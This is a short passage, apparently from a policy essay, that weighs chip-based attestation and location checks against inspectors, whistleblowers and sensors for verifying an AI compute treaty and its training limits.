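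Premise 6 is therefore strongest for attestation and location checks. Recent chips can already support them, and repeating a check remotely costs much less than sending an inspector to every server. The premise fails for a limit on training because inspectors, whistleblowers and simple sensors could be in place years before new chips. Built-in mechanisms might eventually verify a low limit more precisely than any of these, if chip makers solved the security problems. A treaty signed in 2027 would have to start with methods that work on existing chips and set its first limit high enough that their errors wouldn't matter.
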